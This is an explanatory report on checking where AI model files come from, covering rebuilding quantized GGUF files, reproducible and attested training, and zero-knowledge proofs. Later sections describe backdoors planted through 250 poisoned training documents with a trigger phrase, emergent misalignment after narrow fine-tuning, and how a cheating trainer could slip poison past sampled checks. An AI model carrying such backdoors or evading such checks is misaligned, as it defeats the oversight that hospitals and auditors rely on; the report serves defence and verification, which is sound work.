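Liu and Tsai measured how often converters publish all the necessary information. In August 2026 they took the 200 GGUF repositories most downloaded from Hugging Face over the previous 30 days. They sampled by popularity to learn about files that people run. Two repositories contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 from 61 publishers. From each they picked one file, preferably in a 4-bit format called Q4_K_M, and downloaded only its header, the first few megabytes, where GGUF files store their settings.

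They then went through a checklist:

1. Can an outsider get the full-precision weights?
2. Did the converter record which program, and which version of it, made the file?
3. Can an outsider get the calibration file, if the converter used one?
4. Did the converter record anything about the build environment, such as the compiler or the type of processor?

None of the 198 files met all four required conditions. For 148 of them (74.7%), an outsider could get the weights and any calibration file, so only the record of the program and its environment was missing.

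The 148 figure is an upper bound. It includes every repository whose named base model has public weights, but a fine-tuned model's base is its parent, which has different weights. When Liu and Tsai counted only repositories that contained a full-precision GGUF file, the number fell to 111. They also assumed that a file with no trace of a calibration file had been made without one, although llama.cpp lets converters hide the use of one.

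The zero was almost inevitable because GGUF has no standard field for the program's version or its build environment, so no converter could have met the second and fourth conditions through the file's standard metadata. Liu and Tsai therefore also searched the model cards. Of the 198 cards, 19 listed the llama.cpp release, nearly all of them from two publishers who use a standard template. None of the 198 listed the compiler, the type of processor or the floating-point setting used for the conversion. Sixty mentioned hardware such as Apple's chips, but only for running the model.

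Liu and Tsai caution that the zero measures what converters disclose and doesn't show that the files are impossible to reproduce. A verifier can guess the missing settings, run the conversion and see whether the hashes match. A match is equally convincing after ten wrong guesses, because an accidental SHA-256 match is practically impossible. If no guess works, the verifier can't tell whether the converter altered the file or used a setting the verifier hasn't tried. By guessing, Liu and Tsai could rebuild at least three of the 198 files. The number that can be rebuilt may be much higher, but finding it would mean repeating the conversion for every repository with obtainable sources.

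### Rebuilding eight files

Liu and Tsai chose four repositories for their trial, all from a converter known as bartowski, who discloses more than most. Each repository contains the full-precision GGUF file and the calibration file, and its model card lists the llama.cpp release. The models were Qwen2.5-7B and three smaller Qwen3.5 models. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild two files for each model, one in the 4-bit format Q4_K_M and one in the 8-bit format Q8_0.

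A model stores its weights in several hundred tables called tensors. Liu and Tsai hashed each tensor separately, which showed them how close each attempt came to matching. They left out the metadata because it includes the calibration file's location on the disk of whoever ran the program.

Of the eight files, only the 8-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B matched when rebuilt from the information on the model cards alone. Two pieces of information were missing for the other seven.

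The first was the recipe, the choice of format for each tensor. "Q4_K_M" sounds like one format for the whole model, but converters can store sensitive tensors with more bits. For the Qwen3.5 models, bartowski had stored some tensors at 32 bits and others at five, six or eight, which differs from llama.cpp's standard preset. The published file's header lists each tensor's format, so Liu and Tsai could copy the recipe. They tested this on all 23 versions of the smallest model. None matched with the standard presets, but all 23 matched with the copied recipe on an x86 processor, the type in most PCs and servers.

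The second was a compiler setting for floating-point arithmetic. Processors round the result of each calculation. Suppose a processor keeps three digits and computes 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. The product is 1.0201, which it rounds to 1.02, so the answer is 0. Many processors can also do the multiplication and subtraction in one fused step and round only at the end, which gives 0.0001. Intel's compiler uses fused operations by default, and they can be more precise (Intel, 2026).

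Either answer is acceptable for most purposes. But when two scales are almost equally good for a block of weights, a tiny rounding difference can decide which one the program keeps, which may change the codes in that block. The llama.cpp release for the Qwen3.5 models doesn't fuse these steps on x86 by default, but does on ARM processors such as those in recent Macs. A volunteer with a Mac and an auditor with a PC could therefore follow the same instructions honestly and get different files.

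The table shows how many tensors matched in each attempt:

| File | Tensors in the file | x86, model card only | x86, with recipe | ARM, with recipe | ARM, with recipe, fusing off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, 4-bit | 335 | 260 | 335 | 193 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, 4-bit | 335 | 260 | 335 | 193 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, 4-bit | 441 | 341 | 441 | 252 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit | 339 | 170 | 170 | 141 | 141 |
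| Qwen3.5-0.8B, 8-bit | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, 8-bit | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, 8-bit | 441 | 393 | 441 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8-bit | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 |

With the right recipe and floating-point setting, seven of the eight files matched completely on x86 and five on ARM. In each of the two files that failed only on ARM, the mismatch was in a single tensor containing blocks in which every weight is zero. x86 and ARM produce different codes for these blocks, but the codes represent the same numbers.

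No rebuild of the 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B matched the published file. bartowski, who converted it, used an older release of llama.cpp, which adapts the compiled program to the machine that compiles it, and nobody recorded which machine that was. Liu and Tsai tried six combinations of processor, compiler and setting, and at best half the tensors matched. Four untampered rebuilds of a smaller model from the same release gave three different results, none of which matched the published file. Nothing suggests that bartowski tampered with either model, but a rebuild can't clear him without the missing settings. Statistical comparison can't replace an exact match here, because a carefully placed alteration can pass for ordinary rounding differences.

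All these files come from one converter who publishes unusually good records, so the trial shows roughly the best an outsider can do today. The trial covers more than one family of models. A 3-billion-parameter Granite model from IBM, which bartowski converted with a newer release, also matched completely once Liu and Tsai added the recipe.

### The proposed change to llama.cpp

Other programmers have run into the same setting. *Resolve #883*, a correction to software from the mobile-phone standards body 3GPP, describes how Apple's compiler began to fuse these steps by default in version 14, after which the software's output was no longer identical bit for bit. The programmers fixed it by adding a compiler option that turns fusing off. For banks, a different result on another platform can invalidate figures that the business side has already approved, according to *Reproducible floating-point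 results*, a paper for the C++ standards committee.

In July 2026 a developer proposed the same option for the quantization code in llama.cpp. Liu and Tsai tested it on a recent release with four formats. x86 and ARM machines produced different files for three of the formats without the option, and identical files for all four with it. Debian's usual trouble is with dates and folder names, but these differences were in the weights themselves, so cleaning up the metadata could not have removed them.

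The option seems to have a negligible effect on model quality. Liu and Tsai measured the perplexity of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which is lower when the model predicts text better. It was 10.744 without the option and 10.750 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. They didn't repeat this with other models or tasks.

According to Liu and Tsai, llama.cpp had not merged the proposal as of September 2026. People who convert models don't have to wait, because anyone who compiles the program can add the option. They would still need to record that they added it, along with the release and the type of processor, because the option doesn't remove the difference in all-zero blocks.

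### The calibration file

So far Liu and Tsai had used bartowski's own calibration file. A stricter verifier would want to regenerate the file, so they tried this for the smallest Qwen3.5 model. They had the same weights, llama.cpp release and sample text as bartowski, and they checked the text's hash.

The new file had the same structure, with 186 entries and the same count of text units in each, but no entry had exactly the same values. The typical difference was about 0.0055%. The x86 and ARM results also differed from each other, and turning fusing off made no difference on ARM. Liu and Tsai presume that bartowski used a set-up they hadn't tried.

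These differences are tiny, but when Liu and Tsai quantized the model with their own calibration file, 141 of its 335 tensors came out different. So the converter has to publish the calibration file itself, and the verifier has to use that exact file.

A rebuild still can't catch a dishonest converter who chooses the calibration statistics to suit himself, publishes them and quantizes the model with them, because every rebuild would match. The calibration file only influences how the program rounds the weights, which presumably limits the damage, but Liu and Tsai didn't measure by how much. The hospital could at least prefer converters who use a well-known text and publish it, since an outsider's version should then be very close to theirs.

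The first step in the conversion also needs checking, because the lab signed its own files but not the volunteer's 16-bit GGUF file. Liu and Tsai repeated the format change for one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on another machine and reproduced bartowski's 16-bit file exactly. A newer version of the conversion script gave the same weights but different metadata, so the record should also include the script's version.

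### What a converter would have to publish

A volunteer who wants others to be able to check a 4-bit file would have to publish these things:

| Item | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The lab's repository, the exact revision and the hashes of its files | The verifier may start from different weights |
| The 16-bit GGUF file, or its hash and the version of the script that made it | Nobody can connect the 4-bit file to the lab's signature |
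| The format of every tensor | The standard preset may give different tensors |
| The calibration file and its hash, or a statement that there was none | A recomputed file gives different weights |
| The llama.cpp release, compiler, build options and type of processor | A mismatch could be either tampering or a different build |
| The tokenizer, chat template and other metadata | The weights may match while the instructions around them differ |

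The volunteer would list all this in one manifest, add the hash of the finished file and sign it. Most of this could be automated, because the computer doing the conversion has this information. A tool called ggufpacker already packages the inputs for the files it makes and checks that other machines can reproduce them exactly.

General standards don't yet require everything a verifier needs to rebuild a converted model. A draft submitted to the IETF, the body that publishes internet standards, includes hashes of the source weights, the quantized file and the quantization program. A hash identifies the program, but a verifier with another kind of processor can't use it to build an equivalent one. SLSA, a framework for recording how software was built, lets builders record the calibration file and the build settings but doesn't require either. None of the specifications that Liu and Tsai examined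 requires the converter to link the calibration file to the model made with it.

With such a manifest, not every user has to repeat the conversion. Liu and Tsai propose that independent rebuilders run it and post signed results, both matches and mismatches, to a public log. The hospital would look up its file there, much as a Debian user looks up a package. It would have to trust that at least one rebuilder is honest. A false report of a mismatch would be a nuisance, but anyone with the manifest could disprove it by running the conversion.

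It would be simpler for the hospital to quantize the model itself, which llama.cpp can do on an ordinary processor. The IT department would download the lab's 16-bit files, check the lab's signature, run the two steps and record the hash of the result. The hospital would then not have to trust a volunteer. It would need to make a calibration file or do without one, and other people's test results for the popular download wouldn't strictly apply to its own copy. For an organisation with an IT department, this still seems better than waiting for volunteers to change their habits.

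Rebuilding remains useful for the many people who will keep downloading ready-made files, and for an auditor who has to examine the file a hospital used last year. A match shows only that the quantized file came from its source weights. It doesn't rule out that somebody prepared those weights to misbehave after an honest conversion, and it doesn't show how the lab trained them, a process outsiders can rarely repeat.

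### Checking a random sample

A verifier might hope to save work by rebuilding only part of the file. The converter would publish a Merkle root computed over small pieces of the 4-bit file, and the verifier would pick some pieces at random, quantize the matching source weights and compare. If the file has N pieces, somebody has altered m of them and the verifier checks k, the probability of finding at least one altered piece is

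P = 1 − C(N−m, k) / C(N, k)

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k pieces out of N, and C(N−m, k) is the number of ways to choose k pieces that are all unaltered. Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that the verifier misses every altered piece.

If a verifier checks k = 10,000 of a file's N = 1,000,000 pieces, each altered piece has a 99% chance of being left out of the sample. With m = 100 altered pieces, the chance that all of them are left out is about 0.99^100, or 37%, so the verifier finds the tampering about 63% of the time. With only one altered piece, the chance of finding it is 1%.

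| Altered pieces | Probability that a 1% sample finds one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | About 10% |
| 100 | About 63% |
| 500 | More than 99% |

If an attacker alters 100 pieces, the verifier has to check about 30,000 pieces for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the changes. For the same chance of catching a single change, it has to check 950,000, nearly the whole file. An attacker who knows this will alter as few pieces as possible, and a few well-chosen changes can be enough to do harm.

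For real models, the savings mostly disappear. Liu and Tsai consider a model with seven billion weights, split into about 27 million pieces of 256 weights each. If 100 pieces have been altered, checking about 810,000 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Each piece comes with about 800 bytes of neighbouring hashes from the Merkle tree, so the proof can reach 0.65 GB. The verifier also needs the matching source weights. If the lab signed only one hash for the whole source file, the verifier has to download all 14 GB to check those weights, and may as well rebuild the entire model.

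Sampling works better for finding accidents. If a converter used the wrong setting and 1% of the pieces came out differently, a sample of 500 pieces would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time.

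## Checking claims about training without repeating it

A rebuild can connect the hospital's 4-bit file to the lab's 16-bit weights, but it can't show how the lab got those weights. Suppose the lab says it made discharge-model by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on a named set of French clinical notes and nothing else. If the lab also trained on the test letters of a public benchmark, its published score is weak evidence of how well the model handles new letters. The model may also have a backdoor if somebody secretly added a few hundred documents to the data.

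The weights contain no readable record of any of this. Researchers can look for traces, such as text the model has memorised or watermarks planted in the data. *OVIG* (2026), a paper on checking outsourced training, describes these methods as useful for showing that a model was trained on certain data, but not for establishing that the trainer followed the declared process. They are weakest at checking the "and nothing else" part of the claim, because finding traces of the declared notes doesn't rule out other data.

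### Why outsiders rarely repeat the training

The most direct check would be to train the model again and compare hashes, but most models take too much compute to retrain. Meta reported using 1.46 million GPU hours to train the eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, or about 167 years on a single GPU. Fine-tuning takes far less compute, but the outsider would also need the training data, and a lab that used clinical notes can't share them. Meta hasn't published Llama's training data either.

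Even someone with the money and data to repeat the training would normally get different weights because of rounding, which also caused mismatches in the quantized files. In training, the rounded result also depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a processor again keeps three digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. Adding from left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00 twice and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01. A GPU splits a long sum across thousands of parallel units, and different GPUs split it differently. Training updates the weights many thousands of times, and each update starts from the result of the last, so the differences grow.

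### Training that others can replay

The AI company Gensyn has trained a model in a way that removes this variation. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.6 billion weights for which anyone can replay any single training update and get the same bits, whether on an NVIDIA GPU, a recent Mac or an ordinary processor.

They did this by holding constant everything that usually varies. Every machine adds numbers in the same order and avoids the fused operations that caused trouble in quantization. All the machines treat extremely small numbers as zero, because Apple's GPUs already do. The program computes each random number from a starting value and a position, so the result doesn't depend on how many processors share the work. The same starting value determines the order of the training data. An auditor can then use a single machine to do the work of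 the cluster's 48 GPUs one after another, combine the results in the original order and compare the new weights with the published hash for that update.

This made training much slower:

| Method | Tokens per second on 8 GPUs | Tokens per second on 48 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PyTorch | 288,000 | 1,136,000 |
| Reproducible, without hashes | 42,100 | 217,500 |
| Reproducible, with a hash after every update | 40,000 | 169,400 |

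Donaghy and colleagues report that reproducible training takes about five times as long as ordinary training. That ratio was measured on 48 GPUs without hashes, but the released model was trained with hashes, which raise the ratio to 6.7. The team expects to remove most of the time added by hashing by moving that work to the GPU. The gap could be wider on a faster network, because the cluster's slow network held back PyTorch more than the reproducible version.

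To save time, the team trained the model with 8-bit numbers, and it was slightly worse at predicting text than a 16-bit version trained on the same data. The 8-bit model was also trained on only a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size, and scores below it on benchmarks.

Auditing the run would take a lot of computation. It had roughly 85,000 updates, and one of the cluster's GPUs would need about 15 minutes to replay each at the measured speed. Complete checkpoints are available only for every hundredth update, so checking the last update before a checkpoint probably means replaying the whole block of 100, which would take that GPU about a day. The team hopes that many volunteers will each replay part of the run. They would need to cover nearly all of it, because a backdoor may need only a few training examples. They would also all use Gensyn's proprietary arithmetic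 library, so a flaw in it could go unnoticed in every replay.

An auditor who rents the same type of GPU as the lab needs less, because many machine-learning programs have a deterministic mode that gives identical results on identical machines, though not across different ones. *DASH* (2026) reports that this mode can slow FlashAttention-3, a widely used component for training language models, by up to 37.9%. A better schedule for the calculations made the affected part up to 1.28 times faster. Companies increasingly train deterministically anyway because it helps them find faults.

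### Referees and spot checks

If an auditor repeats a whole training run and gets different weights, somebody has to decide who is wrong. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) gives this job to a judge with little computing power. The trainer and the auditor each keep hashes of the weights throughout the run. They first compare the hashes from the middle. If these match, the dispute lies in the second half, and otherwise it lies in the first. They then halve the disputed part in the same way until they reach the first update on which they disagree, which takes 17 comparisons for a run of 85,000 updates. The judge repeats only that update and can penalise the trainer for false training or the auditor for a false alarm.

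The procedure fails if honest runs differ, because the two sides would then disagree almost from the start. *Verde* (2025), which also uses a referee, avoids this with the arithmetic library that Gensyn later used for Open-1B. A referee reduces the judge's work, but the auditor still has to repeat the training and needs the lab's data and settings to do it.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) move the work of replaying training to the trainer. A checking program runs alongside the training and records short fingerprints of the weights and data before and after each update. It replays about 1% of the updates, chosen at random, and signs the whole record. Outsiders can then check the record with little computation and without seeing the training method. For a model of two billion weights on two GPUs, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory.

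In their tests, this caught nearly every attempt to add enough undeclared text to poison a model, but the attacker spread the text evenly over the run. A trainer who put all of it into one update would escape a check of 1% of the updates 99 times out of 100, although a backdoor learned in a single update might not survive the rest of the training.

A bigger worry is that the checking program runs on the trainer's own computer. Liu and Sharma hide the program's signing key inside scrambled code and assume that the trainer can't extract or imitate it. This kind of protection has a poor record. Cryptographers broke the best-known early design, from 2002, within about two years. The method seems suitable for a research leaderboard, where cheats have limited time and money, but less suitable for a company with a lot at stake.

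### Three substitutes for repeating the training

Most publishers will do none of this, so a verifier usually has to settle for one of three other kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What the publisher provides | What the verifier needs | Whom the verifier trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed provenance statement | A signed list of inputs, settings and outputs | The signer's public key | The publisher, or the service that ran the training |
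| Hardware attestation | A similar list signed by a security chip | The chip maker's root certificate and the hashes of the expected software | The chip maker, whoever controls the machine, and whoever inspected the software |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A proof file and a value that fixes the hidden inputs | A program that checks such proofs | The mathematics and the people who wrote the proof program |

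### The publisher's signed word

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an OpenSSF framework, defines a standard form for provenance statements. For discharge-model, one might contain:

```
output:      discharge-model, root hash
made by:     training service at example-lab.org
settings:    fine-tuning, 3 passes over the data
inputs:      Llama 3.1 8B, hash
             French clinical notes, hash
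             training script, hash
```

SLSA's levels concern who writes this statement. At build level 1, the statement only has to exist. At level 2, a hosted build service produces and signs it. At level 3, the service must also keep its signing key out of reach of the job it runs, so a researcher who edits the training script can't forge the statement. This helps against one dishonest employee or an intruder with limited access. It helps less if the lab runs the service itself, as it may well do when training on its own cluster, because the hospital would still be relying on the lab.

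A bill of materials has a wider scope. CycloneDX, a standard format for such lists, has a machine-learning version that lists a model's components. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, describe documents that would also cover training costs and legal compliance. The US Army asked companies for information on AI bills of materials in November 2023. Aguirre and Millet point out that an AI bill of materials is harder to test than one for ordinary software, because outsiders usually can't retrain the model.

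The IETF draft on attesting a model's lifecycle, cited earlier for its hash of the quantization program, also lets a publisher state how far each layer of a quantized model may differ from the original. Liu and Tsai warn that a small, well-placed change could stay within such limits. The draft is an individual submission, which anyone can make, and not an adopted standard.

With any of these formats, a lab can still list the hash of a clean dataset and train on something else. But a signed statement commits the lab to one account of what it trained on. If a regulator later obtains the clinical notes and their hash doesn't match, the lab can't claim that it meant a different set. The statement takes almost no effort to produce and is worth having when the publisher has a reputation to lose.

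### From hashed inputs to a certificate signed by a chip

With hardware attestation, a security chip signs the statement, rather than the lab doing so. A simple example is AICert, a tool from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, and Mithril Security, the start-up behind PoisonGPT. It uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip on most server motherboards that stores keys and records what the computer has loaded.

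A TPM keeps this record in registers that a program can add to but not overwrite. Whenever the computer loads something, the TPM calculates

new value = H(old value + H(item))

in the same notation as the Merkle trees. Each value depends on everything before it, so software that loads later can't erase an earlier entry. The process then runs roughly as follows:

1. The machine starts, and the TPM records hashes of the firmware, the program that starts the operating system, and important system files.
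2. AICert hashes the training code, the settings and the data.
3. The machine fine-tunes the model on its GPU.
4. AICert hashes the finished weights and ties them to the earlier hashes.
5. The TPM signs the result with its attestation key, which is supposed never to leave the TPM.

Millet, in *AICert v1.0*, calls the result an unforgeable model card. The hospital checks the signature, compares the weights' hash with that of its own copy, and compares the software's hashes with those of a version somebody has inspected. The last comparison is essential because the TPM attests only to which software was running, and the record of which data was used comes from that software. AICert is open source, so outsiders can inspect it.

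The certificate contains only a hash of the data. Anyone with the dataset can check it against the hash, but has to read the data to find out whether it includes copyrighted or poisoned text. Aguirre and Millet correctly list the detection of poisoned data as unsolved, although they write earlier that a verifier could confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors. AICert also wouldn't detect a backdoor that was already in Llama 3.1, because it covers only fine-tuning.

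At its release in July 2024, AICert ran only on Microsoft's Azure cloud and only with data publicly available online, so a lab training on clinical notes couldn't have used it. No third party had audited it. It also relied on virtual TPMs, software versions of the TPM security chip that the cloud company provides, so a verifier had to trust Microsoft as well.

EQTY Lab, a start-up, sells a more ambitious form of attestation. In *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, a talk on behalf of the company, Morrison describes certificates for the training, tuning and benchmarks of a medical-imaging model on Intel and NVIDIA chips. She puts the computing overhead at 10%. This figure comes from the seller, but if it is accurate, attestation requires far less extra computing than reproducible training.

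### Checking a chip's statement offline

The hospital doesn't have to contact the chip maker at the moment it checks an attestation. AMD's server processors, for example, can isolate a virtual machine and sign a report on the software it started with. The signature leads back to AMD through a chain like the one for websites:

```
AMD root certificate
    |
AMD intermediate certificate
    |
certificate for one particular chip
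    |
report with a hash of the software
```

Anjuna's *Verifying AMD SEV-SNP attestation in an air-gapped environment*, a guide from a company that sells software for this hardware, explains how to do the check without a network. Someone downloads the chip's certificate, the two AMD certificates and AMD's revocation list on a connected machine and carries them to the offline one. The program then validates each signature up to AMD's root and confirms that AMD hasn't revoked any of the certificates. The hospital must also compare the software hash in the report with the one it expects, since a genuine chip will sign a report on any software.

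Anjuna's program stops if it has no current revocation list, and by default it discards a stored list after 24 hours. An offline site can switch off that limit and rely on the list's own expiry date. Checking against a current list suits a server that is running now. If the hospital checks a training certificate three years later, it also needs to know whether a revoked chip was already compromised on the day of the training. Stolen signing keys raise the same dating problem.

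This means the hospital has to trust the chip maker instead of the lab. The maker could certify a fake chip, and anyone who extracts the key from a real one can sign false reports about any model. In 2025, researchers published physical attacks that defeated the protections in this kind of hardware from Intel and AMD. Both companies replied that their products are not designed to stop attackers with this kind of physical access to a machine.

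That is a fair answer for a customer who rents a server and worries about other customers. It is less reassuring for claims about training, because a lab with its own data centre has physical access to the machines and a reason to cheat. An attestation from a rented machine is therefore better evidence than one from the lab's own data centre, although the hospital then has to trust the cloud company not to help the lab cheat.

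### Test results from inside the hardware

The same hardware can sign a test score. Morrison, who spent 17 years in the US federal government, says companies still send regulators their test reports as PDFs, many containing screenshots. A regulator can't tell from a screenshot which model produced the score.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype for audits where the developer and auditor don't trust each other. The developer doesn't want to reveal its weights, and the auditor doesn't want to reveal the test questions because the developer could train on them. Both send their material to an enclave, an isolated part of a computer designed so that even the machine's operator can't read its memory.

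The enclave starts from a published software image and creates a new key pair. The hardware signs a statement, called an attestation, that ties the public key to that image. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation and then encrypt their files so that only the enclave can open them. The enclave runs the test in a further layer of isolation, in case the test code or the model is malicious, and releases a single overall score. A final attestation ties the score to the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions, and goes into a public log. A hospital with the model's files can compare their hash with the one in the log.

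The team tested a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B in an enclave on Amazon's cloud, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks:

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Score on multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| GPU, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

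By Schnabl and colleagues' prices, running the model in an enclave costs about 48 times as much as running it on a GPU. Their summary gives 21.7 times, but that figure is for four ordinary CPU cores without an enclave. The enclave takes 15 hours to process 100,000 tokens, compared with about eight minutes on the GPU. Most of the extra cost comes from running the model on a CPU, and the enclave itself roughly doubles the price. They expect an overhead as small as five times with GPUs that support attestation.

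A developer can quantize a model inside an enclave and get an attestation that links the smaller copy to the original. Schnabl and colleagues suggest this would let an audit of the copy count for the full model. But the 16-bit model scored 7.5 points higher than the smaller copy, although the two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could take in at once. It would be safer to apply each score only to the exact file tested.

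A hospital with an open model and a public benchmark can run the test itself. Attested results are more useful when the questions are secret or the weights are private, but they still require the hospital to trust the hardware, which in the prototype means trusting Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on several makers' hardware so that people can choose which maker to trust, but the weights or questions could leak from each additional system. Even a correctly attested score describes only the model's answers to the questions in that test.

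### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. The model's publisher first releases a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without disclosing them. It then proves, for example, that the committed weights give a certain score on a certain text. Anyone can check the proof, usually much faster than they could repeat the calculation.

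It may seem odd that a check can be so much cheaper than the calculation. Most of a language model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers, and in the 1970s the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds described a shortcut for checking this. Suppose somebody claims that A × B = C. The checker picks a random column of numbers, r, and compares A × (B × r) with C × r:

```
A = | 1  2 |    B = | 5  6 |    C = | 19  22 |    r = | 1 |
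    | 3  4 |        | 7  8 |        | 43  50 |        | 2 |

B × r       = (17, 23)
A × (17,23) = (63, 143)
C × r       = (63, 143)
```

The results agree. If C had contained 51 instead of 50, the last line would have been (63, 145) and would not have matched. For tables with 4,096 rows and columns, computing the full product takes about 69 billion multiplications of individual numbers, and the check takes about 50 million. The claimant must commit to C before the checker picks r, since anyone who knew r in advance could invent a false C that passes.

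This shortcut reveals all the numbers. Zero-knowledge systems use related methods, mainly sumcheck, but apply them to commitments instead of the numbers. Operations other than addition and multiplication are harder to express this way and often take up most of the computing time.

Cryptographic proofs take the most computation when they are used to verify training. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares earlier systems, including Kaizen, which needs almost 15 minutes to prove a single update of an image model with 10 million weights. At that rate, proving as many updates as Open-1B's training run had would take more than two years, even though the image model is about 160 times smaller than Open-1B.

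*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) and *VeriLoRA* (2025) reduce the work by proving only the training of a LoRA adapter. Other recent work proves what a finished model computes. *Sable* (2026) does this for a model of 32 billion weights, and *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) includes timings for much smaller models on an ordinary processor.

| Source | What the proof covers | Model size | Proving time |
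|---|---|---|---|
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One fine-tuning step on 2,048 tokens | Adapters of two sizes | 17 or 31 seconds |
| *VeriLoRA* | Fine-tuning | 3 to 13 billion weights | 122 to 249 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | A test score on 512 tokens | 1.1 to 13 billion | 41 to 131 seconds |
| *Sable* | A model's output, without hiding the weights | 32 billion | About 15 to 25 seconds per 1,000 tokens |
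| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | A model's output on 16 tokens | GPT-2 Large, under 1 billion | 526 seconds |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the hardware and the statements differ. At 17 seconds a step, proving 10,000 steps of fine-tuning would take about two days, which is slow but conceivable for a hospital-sized project. A laptop could check the final proof in under 0.2 seconds. The figures for *VeriLoRA* probably don't cover a complete run, since fine-tuning repeats the same calculations many times.

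The largest named model is Llama-2-70B, in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026). That paper's method proves only a random sample of the model's layers, and the result comes from a single run. *Sable* mentions a system called FlashProve, which proved a much larger model than the one in *Sable*, hid the weights, and took about as long per weight in use.

Older estimates can make these proofs look slower than they are. *DiFR* (2025) reports that the 2024 system zkLLM takes 803 seconds to prove each pass through a model of 13 billion weights, and repeats an estimate of 18 days for an answer of 2,000 tokens. The 18-day estimate assumes a separate proof for every token, but *Sable*'s figures for the same system imply that the 803 seconds covered about 2,000 tokens at once. Proving a finished answer in one pass would therefore take minutes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*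 (2026) measured 388 seconds for zkLLM to produce a proof for a model of seven billion weights, and 2.4 seconds to check it.

Liang and colleagues offer an alternative to the attested test. The auditor decides what to measure, the publisher commits to the weights, and then the auditor chooses the test texts. The publisher can't adjust the model to suit the texts and never has to reveal the weights. Unlike in the enclave, the publisher sees the texts, so the auditor needs new ones each time. Despite its title, *zkLLMPoT* describes a proof of a model's score, not of how the model was trained. Its proving times are sums of separate measurements on artificial inputs, so a complete proof might take longer.

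A verifier still has to trust the people who write the proof program to translate the model into equations correctly. Many systems use a whole-number copy of the weights, which may behave slightly differently from the original. In some systems, the verifier must also trust whoever created the starting values, because that person could forge proofs by keeping a secret copy of the numbers used to generate those values. *Seal, Then Sample* used starting values generated locally for testing, which is fine for an experiment but wouldn't convince an outsider.

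The commitment also differs from the SHA-256 hash in the lab's manifest. If the lab published a proof about the training of discharge-model, the hospital would need to confirm that the commitment and the files on its server correspond to the same weights. The lab could make this possible by publishing what is needed to recompute the commitment from the files. Without this information, the proof could be valid but apply to a different model.

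## What a verified file leaves unknown about behaviour

Suppose discharge-model passes every check so far. Its files match the manifest, the signature came from the lab's account, an outsider has rebuilt the 4-bit copy, and a security chip has certified the list of training data. The hospital still doesn't know what the model will write about new patients.

Better signatures wouldn't show how a model behaves, because checking a signature doesn't involve running the model. Behaviour depends on what the weights compute from each input, and nobody can try more than a tiny share of the possible inputs. Llama 3.1's tokenizer has about 128,000 different tokens, so there are about 10^2,553 possible inputs of 500 tokens, roughly a page of text. Nearly all of them are nonsense, but a nonsense input can still trigger a backdoor.

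A signature can be equally valid whether an honest lab made a poor model, an outsider slipped harmful material into an honest lab's data, or the lab built in hidden behaviour on purpose.

### Honest publishers with flawed models

Most disappointing models probably involve no attack or dishonesty. The models in Lausanne were bad at picking out identifying details, and no attacker was involved. If the lab fine-tuned and tested discharge-model only on notes about adults, the model might get children's doses wrong, and the lab could still honestly sign its benchmark score.

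Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on subjects unrelated to the training data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites research on "emergent misalignment", in which training language models on a narrow task made them behave badly on many others. A lab that tested a model only on the task it was trained for could easily miss this.

### 250 poisoned documents

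Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where outsiders can plant documents. Earlier research assumed that an attacker would control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. Large models train on so much text that planting even this share would be unrealistic, so they seemed fairly safe.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. At random points in the text, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They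 trained every combination three times, which made 72 models.

With 250 documents, the backdoor worked at every size. The largest model read 260 billion tokens, and the poison was a minute part of them:

250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

After the trigger, the perplexity of the models' text rose by more than 200, and text was already visibly broken at a rise of 50. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally. The attack failed with 100 documents.

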